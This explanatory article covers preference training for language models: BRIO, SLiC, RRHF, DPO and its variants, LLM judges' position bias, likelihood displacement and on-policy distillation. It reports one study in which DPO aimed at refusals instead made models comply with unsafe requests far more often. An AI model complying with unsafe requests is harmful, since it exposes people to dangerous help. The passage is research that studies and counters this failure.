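The strongest BART model was trained to rank candidates, with Llama-2's summaries as references. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to GPT-3.5's, but the co-authors slightly preferred GPT-3.5's, by 28 to 25. Their preference was clearer on whether the summary covered the important points, at 34 to 22. GPT-4 took no part in training the BART model, so the model can't have learned GPT-4's preferences from its rankings. More likely, GPT-4 was an unreliable judge of summaries this close in quality, though the co-authors' preference was also too small to be certain.

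GPT-4's choices depended heavily on the order of the two summaries. It chose the second one 74% of the time, and when Liu, Shi and colleagues swapped the order, it switched to the other summary in 51% of cases. A judge that ignored the texts and chose the second one 74% of the time would switch in about 61% of cases, so GPT-4 was responding to the content, but not strongly. GPT-3.5 switched in 45% of cases.

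The team always tested both orders and averaged the results, so neither model benefits from its position. Averaging can't show which summary is preferred when the judge's choice changes with the order. Averages over many articles are more reliable, but they still include any consistent bias that the judge doesn't share with people, such as favoring longer summaries.

By another measure, agreement with the majority of the co-authors, GPT-4 was no worse than a typical crowd worker. It scored 0.105, compared with 0.062 for individual crowd workers and 0.166 for the crowd workers' majority vote. Liu, Shi and colleagues advised against relying on language models alone to compare systems of similar quality. These figures apply to the GPT-4 of early 2023, and current models may be more consistent.

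### DPO and imitation on the same summaries

Imitation may help a more capable summariser less, because the model can already write fluent summaries. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* with Llama-3 8B, a chat model with eight billion parameters. They built the FeedSum data set from 14,000 documents, including news articles, medical papers, interviews and meetings. Thirteen models of very different ability, from BART to GPT-4-turbo, summarised each document.

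The ranker was the larger Llama-3 70B. Rather than asking it for an overall impression, Song and colleagues had it check each summary in small steps with a method called FineSurE:

- It looked for factual errors in each sentence. The share of sentences without errors was the summary's faithfulness.
- It split the human reference summary into short key facts and checked which of them the summary contained. Their share was the summary's completeness.
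- It counted the sentences of the summary that expressed at least one key fact. Their share was the summary's conciseness.

GPT-4-turbo's summary of a radio report about a visit by Pakistan's president to Washington had three sentences. It scored 100% for having no sentences with errors, 60% for covering three of the five key facts, and 100% for having only relevant sentences, an average of 87%. A summary by the smaller model Mistral 7B averaged 45%. The two qualified as a preference pair because the chosen summary had to average at least 80% and the rejected one had to be at least 20 points lower. The human reference still determined which facts counted, although it was no longer used as a text to imitate.

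Song and colleagues used 92,000 such pairs to train Llama-3 8B with DPO. For comparison, they trained five other copies by imitation. One imitated the human references, and another the summary with the highest average score for each document. The remaining three imitated the most faithful, most complete or most concise summary. The table shows the main results, including a DPO run with fewer pairs:

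| Training of Llama-3 8B | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.632 |
| Imitation of human references | 0.774 | 0.496 | 0.666 | 0.645 |
| Imitation of the best-scoring summaries | 0.894 | 0.551 | 0.572 | 0.672 |
| DPO, 13,000 pairs | 0.914 | 0.613 | 0.594 | 0.707 |
| DPO, 92,000 pairs | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.735 |

Imitating the human references made the summaries more concise but less faithful and less complete. Imitating the best-scoring summaries worked better, and DPO worked better still. The last three rows all depend on the same ranker's scores, so the source of judgement can't explain the differences between them.

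The amount of training can explain part of DPO's lead over imitation of the best summaries. The full DPO run led by 6.3 points, but it had 6,000 training steps and the imitation runs had 3,000. The smaller DPO run, which also had 3,000 steps, led by 3.5 points. Its 13,000 pairs were close in number to the documents available for imitation, though the comparison is still imperfect because each pair contains two summaries and the learning rates differed.

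Imitation also led the model to copy more from the documents. On a scale based on the share of new words and phrases, the original model scored 0.696 and the DPO model 0.691, while the imitation models ranged from 0.488 to 0.594. Song and colleagues attribute this to having only one reference per document. Another possible reason is that some of the best-scoring summaries came from older models such as BART, which copy a lot. In DPO's pairs, such summaries appeared among both the preferred and the rejected summaries, so training would have favored copying less.

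The quality of the ranker mattered as much as the choice of loss. When Llama-3 8B gave each summary a single score from 1 to 5, DPO left the average at 0.628, no better than without training. Single scores from Llama-3 70B raised it to 0.662. With such coarse scores, the preferred summaries mostly came from large language models and the rejected ones from older models, so Llama-3 learned little new from many of the pairs. Training on one quality at a time could also lower another. Pairs selected for conciseness raised the conciseness score to 0.892 but lowered completeness from 0.583 to 0.493.

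Llama-3 70B also judged the test summaries, using the same FineSurE method. The DPO model was therefore trained to produce summaries that its judge would score highly, and so, less directly, was the model that imitated the best-scoring summaries. Song and colleagues repeated the evaluation with GPT-4o as the judge and again found that DPO improved on the original model, from 0.610 to 0.702. This second evaluation didn't include the imitation models.

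Human annotators checked 420 summaries for errors and key facts. The average score rose from 0.774 for the original Llama-3 8B to 0.879 for the DPO model, which Song and colleagues released as SummLlama. Llama-3 70B, which is nearly ten times as large, scored 0.801 without this training. The annotators thus confirmed that DPO improved the summaries, at least in the respects that the ranker had measured, but only the automated judge compared DPO with imitation.

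A different judge can reverse the result. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) trained summarisers on preferences for factual consistency, then used GPT-4o-mini to compare their overall quality with that of imitation models. GPT-4o-mini preferred the imitation models, and its explanations cited their greater detail. The preference-trained models had left out some of that detail, which reduced the risk of errors. Ranking had moved them towards factual consistency, but GPT-4o-mini's judgement of overall quality also took detail into account.

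### BRIO's loss on newer models

In *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (April 2026), Liu, Ding and Henao used a ranking loss almost identical to BRIO's to train three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They ranked 15 summaries of each document by the sum of their completeness and conciseness scores. Most of the summaries came from FeedSum, and the model being trained wrote one. They replaced BRIO's imitation loss with two other terms. One lowered the probability of the model's own summary if it scored below the best candidate, and the other trained the model to favour completeness or conciseness on request.

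The newer models had the same weakness as BART. Before training, the median correlation between the probabilities of the summaries and their scores was 0 for Llama-3.1 8B, −0.02 for Qwen2.5 7B and −0.03 for Mistral 7B. After training, it rose to 0.15, 0.22 and 0.09, respectively. These improvements are modest, and for more than a quarter of the documents, the trained Llama still ordered the summaries worse than a random ordering would on average.

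The ranking term alone raised Llama's correlation to only 0.07. Adding the term for the model's own summaries doubled this to 0.14, and all three terms together gave 0.15. With the ranking term alone, the model also repeated itself so often that Liu, Ding and Henao left it out of their comparison of summary quality. BRIO-Ctr had also lost its ability to write after training on the ranking loss alone. In the newer study, a penalty on the model's own poor summaries seems to keep its writing usable, which suggests that imitation isn't the only remedy.

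Models whose probabilities ranked summaries better didn't necessarily write better ones. SummLlama's median correlation was just 0.04, in line with Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that preference training often leaves a model's ranking accuracy low. Yet SummLlama and the newly trained Llama both scored 0.76 on a combined measure of completeness and conciseness, up from 0.66 for the untrained Llama. GPT-4o judged the summaries using FineSurE. DPO compares changes in probability from the starting model rather than the probabilities themselves, so it can improve what a model writes without making its probabilities rank existing summaries correctly.

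The two trained models no longer tied when Liu, Ding and Henao also judged them with G-Eval+, in which a language model rates each quality from 1 to 5. The combined score was 3.35 for Llama without summarisation training, 3.42 for their version and 3.18 for SummLlama. The large gain from their training shrank to a small one, and SummLlama scored below the untrained model. Both trained models were trained on scores from FineSurE, which counts key facts and relevant sentences. G-Eval+ may be less accurate, but neither model was trained on its scores.

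People had only a small part in this study. Five annotators compared pairs of summaries that the trained Llama had written under different instructions and chose the more complete one. Their choices matched the instructions 85% of the time. This is good evidence that the model could follow a request for more or less detail, but the annotators didn't compare its summaries with those of the untrained model, SummLlama, or a model trained by imitation.

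## How do later ranking losses differ, and why can they make good answers less likely?

Most ranking losses since BRIO train the model to raise the log-probability of a better answer relative to that of a worse one. They differ in how large a gap they require between the two, whether they correct for length, whether they measure the gap against a frozen copy of the model, and whether they keep an imitation term. These choices seem to matter less than the number of competing methods suggests. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems with DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each. None of the variants did significantly better than DPO.

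Like BRIO's ranking loss, many of these losses can improve while a good answer becomes less likely, as long as the worse answer's likelihood falls faster.

### SLiC's four losses

In the formulas below, ℓ(*y*) is the log-probability of answer *y* given its input, *y*⁺ is the better or chosen answer, *y*⁻ is the worse or rejected one, and λ is a required margin.

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) appeared in the same year as BRIO. In *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) added a third training stage after pretraining and imitation. The model writes several candidates for each training input, then learns to give higher probability to those more similar to the reference answer. They measured similarity by comparing the model's internal representations of the two texts, which avoided training directly on ROUGE, the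 score they reported. This worked about as well as using ROUGE to measure similarity, with average ROUGE gains of 3.20% for internal representations and 3.26% for ROUGE.

They tried four losses, where *q*(*y*) is a candidate's similarity to the reference and candidates *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on run from best to worst:

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{rank}} &= \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda - \ell(y^+) + \ell(y^-)\bigr) \\
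L_{\text{margin}} &= \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda\,[q(y^+) - q(y^-)] - \ell(y^+) + \ell(y^-)\bigr) \\
L_{\text{list}} &= \sum_{i<j} \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda\,(j-i) - \ell(y_i) + \ell(y_j)\bigr) \\
L_{\text{reward}} &= -\sum_i q(y_i)\, \frac{p(y_i)}{\sum_k p(y_k)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The rank loss takes one random pair of candidates and requires a fixed gap between them. The margin loss requires a larger gap when the candidates differ more in quality, so two nearly equal candidates need almost no gap. The list loss is BRIO's hinge loss without the correction for length. The reward loss has no margin and raises the probability-weighted average quality of the candidates, much as minimum risk training does in translation.

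| Loss | Average gain in ROUGE over imitation alone |
|---|---|
| Rank | 4.27% |
| Margin | 3.63% |
| List | 3.49% |
| Reward | 3.47% |

Zhao and colleagues concluded that the order of the candidates matters more than the exact differences in their quality. The evidence is thin, because the four losses score within a percentage point of each other. On one of the four data sets, a collection of Reddit posts, the reward loss had the highest ROUGE-1 score and the rank loss the lowest. All four losses have a much clearer advantage over imitation alone.

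The SLiC experiments also tested two ways of keeping the model close to its earlier training. One was an imitation loss on the reference, as in BRIO. The other penalised differences between the model's token probabilities on the reference text and those of a frozen copy of the model. The average gain was 4.06% with the imitation loss, 4.09% with the frozen copy and 3.48% with neither. SLiC kept about 85% of its benefit without either term, whereas BRIO's ranking-only version could no longer write summaries. The two methods produce and score their candidates differently, so this comparison doesn't show why their results differed.

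SLiC uses the plain sum of log-probabilities, and its models learned to handle length without a separate correction. On CNN/DailyMail, removing the length correction from beam search lowered ROUGE-1 from 44.74 to 39.37 for the imitation model, but only from 46.49 to 46.44 for the SLiC model. SLiC's benefit varied by task. With a two-billion-parameter model, it raised ROUGE-1 from 44.31 to 47.97 on CNN/DailyMail, slightly above BRIO's score, but only from 49.57 to 49.77 on XSum.

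### RRHF

RRHF is a simpler hinge loss for training on preferences. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, put it and a dozen other losses into a common notation. Written for one pair, and leaving aside any correction for length, it is:

$$L_{\text{RRHF}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \ell(y^-) - \ell(y^+)\bigr) - w\,\ell(y^+)$$

The first part has no margin, so it stops applying once the chosen answer is even slightly more probable than the rejected one. The second part, an imitation loss on the chosen answer with weight *w*, always applies. SLiC-HF, a version of SLiC for human feedback, has the same form but adds a margin to the first part.

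### How DPO works

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a reward model *r* to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to earn a high average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the frozen copy of its starting point. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution to this problem has a known form:

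$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Each answer's original probability grows or shrinks according to its reward, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing *Z* would require a sum over every possible text. But the formula can be turned round to express the reward through the probabilities:

$$r(y) = \beta\,[\ell(y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y)] + \beta \log Z$$

*Z* is the same for all answers to one input, so it cancels out of the difference between two rewards. DPO assumes that the probability of people preferring *y*⁺ to *y*⁻ is σ(*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. Putting the two formulas together gives a loss that needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning:

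$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Bigl(\beta\bigl[(\ell(y^+) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y^+)) - (\ell(y^-) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y^-))\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Suppose the model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −25, while the reference policy gives them −22 and −24. The chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 2 and the rejected one's has fallen by 1, so the gap is 3. With β = 0.1, the scaled gap is 0.3, σ(0.3) is 0.574 and the loss is 0.554. At the start of training the model is identical to the reference policy, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.693.

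Unlike a hinge loss, DPO's logistic loss never reaches zero, so it keeps pushing the answers apart, though with decreasing force. In the example, the weight of that push has fallen from 0.050 at the start to 0.043.

### Variants of DPO

IPO replaces the logistic curve with a square. If Δ is the gap inside the square brackets of the DPO formula, the loss is:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \Bigl(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Bigr)^2$$

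With β = 0.1, the target gap is 5, and both larger and smaller gaps count as errors. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes this as a remedy for DPO's tendency to overfit when every comparison has a clear winner.

SimPO removes the reference policy. It divides each log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer, |*y*|, and adds a margin:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\Bigl(\beta\Bigl[\frac{\ell(y^+)}{|y^+|} - \frac{\ell(y^-)}{|y^-|}\Bigr] - \lambda\Bigr)$$

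ORPO has no reference policy either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as imitation plus a penalty on the ratio between the two answers' odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). CPO combines a logistic loss with an imitation term. KTO needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable, not pairs of answers.

| Loss | Form | Required gap | Reference policy | Imitation term |
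|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | Hinge | Grows with distance in rank | No | Yes |
| SLiC (rank loss) | Hinge | Fixed | Optional | Optional |
| RRHF | Hinge | None | No | Yes |
| DPO | Logistic | None | Yes | No |
| IPO | Squared | Fixed target | Yes | No |
| SimPO | Logistic | Fixed | No | No |
| CPO | Logistic | None | No | Yes |
| ORPO | Odds ratio | None | No | Yes |

BRIO and SimPO explicitly correct for length, while SLiC and standard DPO use the log-probability of the whole answer, which tends to be lower for long answers. DPO's reference policy partly offsets this because it also gives long answers low probabilities. BRIO and SLiC's list loss both use a full ranking of candidates, whereas DPO must first split the ranking into pairs.

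In Li's comparison, changing the curve made almost no difference. A hinge version of DPO solved 49.87% of the maths problems and standard DPO solved 49.76%. The highest scores were 53.89% for ORPO and 53.62% for DPO-Positive, a variant that penalises falls in the chosen answer's probability. Neither lead was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With only five runs per loss, even a four-point difference wasn't significant, so the study may have missed smaller real differences.

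SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, at 38.23%. However, Li used β = 0.1 for it, and other researchers have found that much higher values work well. In a separate experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model and the same setting, SimPO had the highest score, 85.82% against 83.85% for DPO, so the ranking of losses at one model size is a poor guide to the ranking at another. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) also found no reliable winner when it compared DPO with IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO on writing product reviews.

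### Why the order often stays wrong

DPO measures improvement over the reference policy, so its loss can fall while the chosen answer remains less probable than the rejected one. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −30. Training has to raise the chosen answer's log-probability by 10 relative to the rejected one's to make them equally probable. At β = 0.1, this requires the loss on that pair to drop from 0.693 to 0.313. If the reference policy favors the rejected answer by 50, the loss has to fall below 0.007. Long answers can easily differ by this much because their log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens.

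Chen, Malladi and colleagues, who found in 2024 that chat models had ranking accuracies close to chance, derived this condition and tested its effect. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human preferences with DPO and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. When the loss on new data was at its lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked in the wrong order. Training had mostly widened the gap in pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

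DPO's ideal solution would do much better. If 90% of people prefer one answer and β is 0.1, perfect training would multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, enough to correct an initial error of almost 22 in log-probability. For four chat models, the team calculated that perfect training would typically have ordered between 93% and 99% of pairs correctly. The models' actual accuracy was less than half as high, so real training falls far short of the ideal solution.

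Ranking answers correctly doesn't guarantee writing good ones, though. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose along with the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. Later, as the model moved further from the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising but that share fell.

### A lower loss with a less likely answer

The DPO example can also continue in a direction that few developers would want. In the last column below, both answers have become less probable than they were in the first example:

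| | Reference policy | First example | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen answer | −22 | −20 | −23 |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −24 | −25 | −35 |
| Gap relative to the reference policy | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| DPO loss (β = 0.1) | 0.693 | 0.554 | 0.313 |

The loss has fallen from 0.554 to 0.313, although the chosen answer is now about 20 times less likely than in the first example and almost three times less likely than before training. Other texts have gained the probability it lost.

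IPO would penalize the result in the last column, because a gap of 10 overshoots its target of 5, but it allows the same problem at a smaller scale. Log-probabilities of −24 and −31 give a gap of exactly 5 and a loss of zero, even though the chosen answer is seven times less likely than before training.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers. It can be harmless, for example if the probability goes to other wordings of the same good answer. The risk depends on how many good answers exist. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct.

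### Why good answers fall with bad ones

A training step that lowers the rejected answer also affects the chosen one, because the same parameters produce both. Chen, Wu and colleagues separated the two effects. Let *g*⁺ and *g*⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which the parameters would have to move to raise each one fastest. Let ρ measure how similar these directions are, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical, and let *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ be the weights that the loss gives to raising the chosen answer and lowering the rejected one. For a small step, the changes are proportional to:

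$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{change in } \ell(y^+) &: \quad a^+ \|g^+\|^2 - a^- \rho\, \|g^+\| \|g^-\| \\
\text{change in } \ell(y^-) &: \quad a^+ \rho\, \|g^+\| \|g^-\| - a^- \|g^-\|^2
\end{aligned}
$$

In the first line, the chosen answer's own update raises its log-probability, and the update aimed at the rejected answer lowers it when ρ is positive. In practice ρ is usually positive, since two answers to the same question tend to have much in common. DPO always gives the two updates equal weight. If both weights are 1, the gradients have lengths of 1 (chosen) and 1.5 (rejected), and ρ is 0.8, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected answer's by 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05. Both fall, but the gap between them grows by 0.85.

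It would be natural to blame long texts or contradictory data. Razin and colleagues ruled these out as necessary causes with an experiment on single words. They took statements with which a model had to agree or disagree in one token, first trained the model to imitate the preferred token, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

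| Model | Preferred over | Probability of the preferred token | Some of the tokens that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, as in the third row, the probability went to variants of the preferred token. When they had similar meanings, much of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. The same thing happened with IPO.

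The geometry of the model explains this. A language model stores a vector for each token and gives high raw scores to tokens whose vectors point in the same direction as its current internal state. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves that state along the difference between their vectors. Suppose these have two components, one for negation and one for emphasis, and "Yes", "No" and "Never" are the only possible tokens. "No" is (1, 0) and "Never" is (1.5, 1), so the difference is (−0.5, −1), which points away from negation. If training moves the state by twice this difference and leaves the vectors alone, the results are:

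| Token | Vector | Change in raw score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Never | (1.5, 1) | −3.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | +1.0 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

"No" is now about 100 times as probable as "Never", up from 8.5 times, so the loss has improved. But "Yes" is six times as probable as before.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes another explanation, a "squeezing effect". When a rejected answer is already unlikely, DPO takes probability from almost all answers and moves it to the one the model was already most confident about. This is harmless if that answer is good, but otherwise it reinforces the model's mistakes.

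### Evidence of harm

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement could undo a model's safety training. They had Llama 3 8B write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests and trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. The model was already fairly cautious, so for more than 70% of the requests both answers were refusals, and the researchers used a reward model to pick the better one. After training, the share of requests that the model refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma 2B it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. As with "No" and "Never", making one refusal less likely also made the other less likely, and the probability moved to answers that complied.

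Longer training makes displacement worse. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, with four passes through the data. Of the chosen summaries that became less probable in the first pass, 99.63% became even less probable in every later pass. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in 51.8% of comparisons after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

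Pipano and colleagues also found a theoretical reason. RLHF's penalty for moving away from the reference policy is supposed to cover every possible answer, but they proved that DPO's loss also follows from a version of the problem in which the penalty covers only the answers in the training data. If some answer outside the data would earn at least as high a reward, the best solution to this version cuts every answer in the data, including the chosen ones, to at most 37% of its original probability.

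In mathematics, displacement can end in a collapse in accuracy. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, trained a small model on correct and incorrect solutions from a larger one. With a very weak penalty (β = 0.001) and a high learning rate, DPO raised accuracy on a standard set of problems to about 81%. Accuracy then dropped sharply, along with the probabilities of both the correct and the incorrect solutions. A stronger penalty and a lower learning rate kept training stable but limited peak accuracy to about 78%. SimPO, which has no reference policy, also collapsed, so the problem isn't specific to methods that use one.

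A chosen answer can become less probable during training and still end up more probable than it was at the start. In *ACPO* (2026), which trained models on images and text, DPO first raised the chosen answers' score relative to the reference policy and then lowered it to about +2, while the rejected answers' score fell to −25. Because the chosen answers' score was still positive, they were more probable than before training.

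### Remedies

If similar answers cause displacement, one solution is to remove them from the data. Razin and colleagues built a score for this from the model's internal representations. If *H*⁺ is the sum of these over all positions of the chosen answer and *H*⁻ the same for the rejected one, the score is:

$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

The score is high when the two sums point in the same direction and the rejected answer's sum is large. When models were trained separately on groups of 512 pairs, the probability of the chosen answers fell most in the groups with the highest scores and rose in those with the lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict displacement, so filtering out pairs just because their wording is similar may not help.

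In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusals fell again when more were kept, so the method wastes most of the data.

Another remedy is to add an imitation loss on the chosen answer, as BRIO and RRHF do. In the DPO example, an imitation term with a weight above 0.08 would make the first example's total loss lower than the later state's. Several methods use this combination, including Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, which trains models on their own explanations. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the added loss prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

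DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the gap only if the chosen answer has become less probable than under the reference policy. In the first example the chosen answer has risen, so no penalty applies. In the later state it has fallen by 1, and a penalty weight above 7 would cut the gap from 10 to less than 3, making the loss higher than in the first example. DPO-Positive scored almost four points above DPO in Li's comparison, which is encouraging but uncertain.

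Other remedies change the balance between the two updates. Chen, Wu and colleagues adjust it during training according to the lengths of the gradients. In the earlier calculation, their method would give the chosen answer 1.5 times the weight of the rejected one. The chosen answer would then rise by 0.3 instead of falling by 0.2, and the rejected one would still fall. On Mistral 7B, the method raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. Most of that gain came from fixing a failed run, since plain DPO had scored only 23% on a multiple-choice science test, about as well as guessing. On Qwen2.5 7B, where DPO had trained normally, the average rose by half a point.

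Xu and colleagues dropped the logistic curve and the reference policy. They raised the average log-probability per token of correct solutions and lowered that of incorrect ones with a fixed weight of 0.8. This prevented the collapse even at a high learning rate. The average score on five sets of maths and science problems was 48.3, compared with 47.7 for equal weights and 47.2 for the best versions of both DPO and SimPO.

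Pipano and colleagues instead let β vary. Their loss, SquaredPO, divides β by the ratio of an answer's current probability to its original one, so β doubles when the chosen answer's probability halves. Chosen summaries still became less probable on average, but by less, and only 4.21% of those that fell in the first pass kept falling in every later one. Long training also did less harm than with DPO. After four passes, the model's summaries beat the original model's in 51.0% of GPT-4's comparisons, which is barely better than no training but far above DPO's 34.7%.

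Keeping the chosen answers probable doesn't guarantee that the rest of the model's abilities survive. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5 4B on questions about company filings, using DPO with a correction for length and an imitation term. The chosen answers kept almost exactly their original probability, and falling rejected answers accounted for more than 96% of the gap. Yuan then tested the model on three related tasks:

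| Task | Covered by the preference pairs | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from a filing | No | −0.6 points |
| Writing a structured request to a search tool | Yes | −3.5 points |
| Sorting a question into one of five categories | No | −30 points |

The imitation term prevented displacement on the training pairs, yet the model lost much of its ability to answer with a short category label. Most chosen answers in the data were analyses of around 200 words, so the imitation term may have contributed by favouring long answers. Yuan didn't train a model without that term, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the ranking loss.

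## Why can a comparison teach something that a gold answer cannot?

Training on preference pairs often improves a model more than imitation does, even though losses such as DPO can make good answers less likely. There are four main explanations. Comparisons rank the many outputs other than the reference. They can correct the model on its own text. They show it what to avoid as well as what to write, and they can let it surpass the people who wrote the references. A pair of answers sampled from the model might help in all four ways, so the most useful experiments remove one possible cause and keep the others.

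### Ordering the other outputs

A reference answer doesn't show how other outputs rank against each other. If this is why comparisons help, they should help most on tasks where answers can be better or worse by degrees, and least on tasks where answers are either right or wrong.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared imitation with preference learning, using pairs of better and worse texts and models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The imitation models learned to reproduce the better text, and a text's score was its average log-probability per token. The preference models learned to output a score directly, with a loss based on the Bradley–Terry model, which DPO also uses.

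The team then measured how often each model scored the better text higher. The preference models did far better on ranked tasks, such as choosing the better of two summaries or the more pleasant of two situations, and their lead often grew with model size. Both kinds of model did about equally well on binary tasks, such as deciding whether an action is morally acceptable or whether a Python function passes its tests.

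Imitation and comparison tied on the moral judgements because there are only two labels, so learning to give the right one a higher probability also gives the wrong one a lower probability. That explanation doesn't work for code, because a function can go wrong in countless ways. Askell and colleagues suggest that imitation did well there because the models had already seen a great deal of Python. Similar experiments on maths problems had given a different result, so comparisons may still help with some right-or-wrong tasks.

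These results support the first explanation, but only for judging text, since the preference models scored text and didn't write any. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports the same weakness in imitation for summaries of Reddit posts. On pairs of summaries from models trained on human feedback, rankings by imitation models' log-probabilities matched people's preferences at most 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Larger imitation models weren't reliably better. A reward model trained on comparisons matched people's preferences 62% of the time.

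### Correcting the model on its own outputs

Imitation trains a model on text someone else wrote, so it doesn't correct the model's own mistakes. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested whether fresh outputs from the model help. They trained a reward model on a fixed set of preference pairs and used it to score new samples. Some runs drew a small batch of samples, updated the model and drew again. Others drew large batches, so the model had already changed by the time it trained on the last samples. The fresh samples added no new human judgement, because the reward model had learned only from the original pairs.

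In a separate test, they used the pairs directly, without new samples, and compared DPO with imitation of the chosen answers. Both tests used simple goals based on the length of an answer:

| Goal | Good answers probable at the start? | Effect of fresher samples | DPO compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible answer | No | Better | Better |
| Shortest possible answer, with training pairs unlike the model's own answers | No | Better, by a larger amount | Better |
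| Answer of average length | Yes | Little difference | Little difference |

Fresh samples helped when the model had to move far from its starting point. Each round makes better answers somewhat more probable, so the model samples them more often in the next round. The same pattern appeared with more realistic instructions and a 1.4-billion-parameter model, though a reward model replaced human judges.

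These experiments support the second explanation, but they still used a ranker. On-policy distillation shows that a model can learn from its own outputs without one. A smaller model, the student, writes an answer, and a stronger model, the teacher, computes how probable it finds each token. In the version that *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the most common, only the tokens that the student actually chose count. *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains how the signal for each token works. If *p* is the student's probability, *q* the teacher's and *ŷ* the student's text, the signal is:

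$$A_t = \log q(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}) - \log p(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

A teacher model's probabilities can provide a training signal without anyone comparing two answers. Suppose the student has written "I took a long" and continues with "walk". The student gives "walk" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, so the signal is +0.69 and training makes "walk" more probable. If the student had continued with "wall", at 0.2 for the student and 0.01 for the teacher, the signal would be −3.0 and training would make "wall" less probable.

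The natural comparison is with a student that imitates answers written by the same teacher, which *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) treats as distillation on the teacher's text instead of the student's. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that training on the student's text often works better and needs much less data. Whose text is used isn't the only difference, though, because the student also receives a different kind of signal. The same paper criticizes training on the student's text because the teacher corrects single tokens of a mistaken solution but never shows how to get from the mistake to a correct ending. When the teacher wrote longer corrections, the success rate on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, rose by 13.4 points.

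*Beyond Passive Imitation* (November 2026) applies the method at an earlier stage of training. The student continues passages from a pretraining collection, and its only feedback is the teacher's probabilities, with no check of whether an answer is right.

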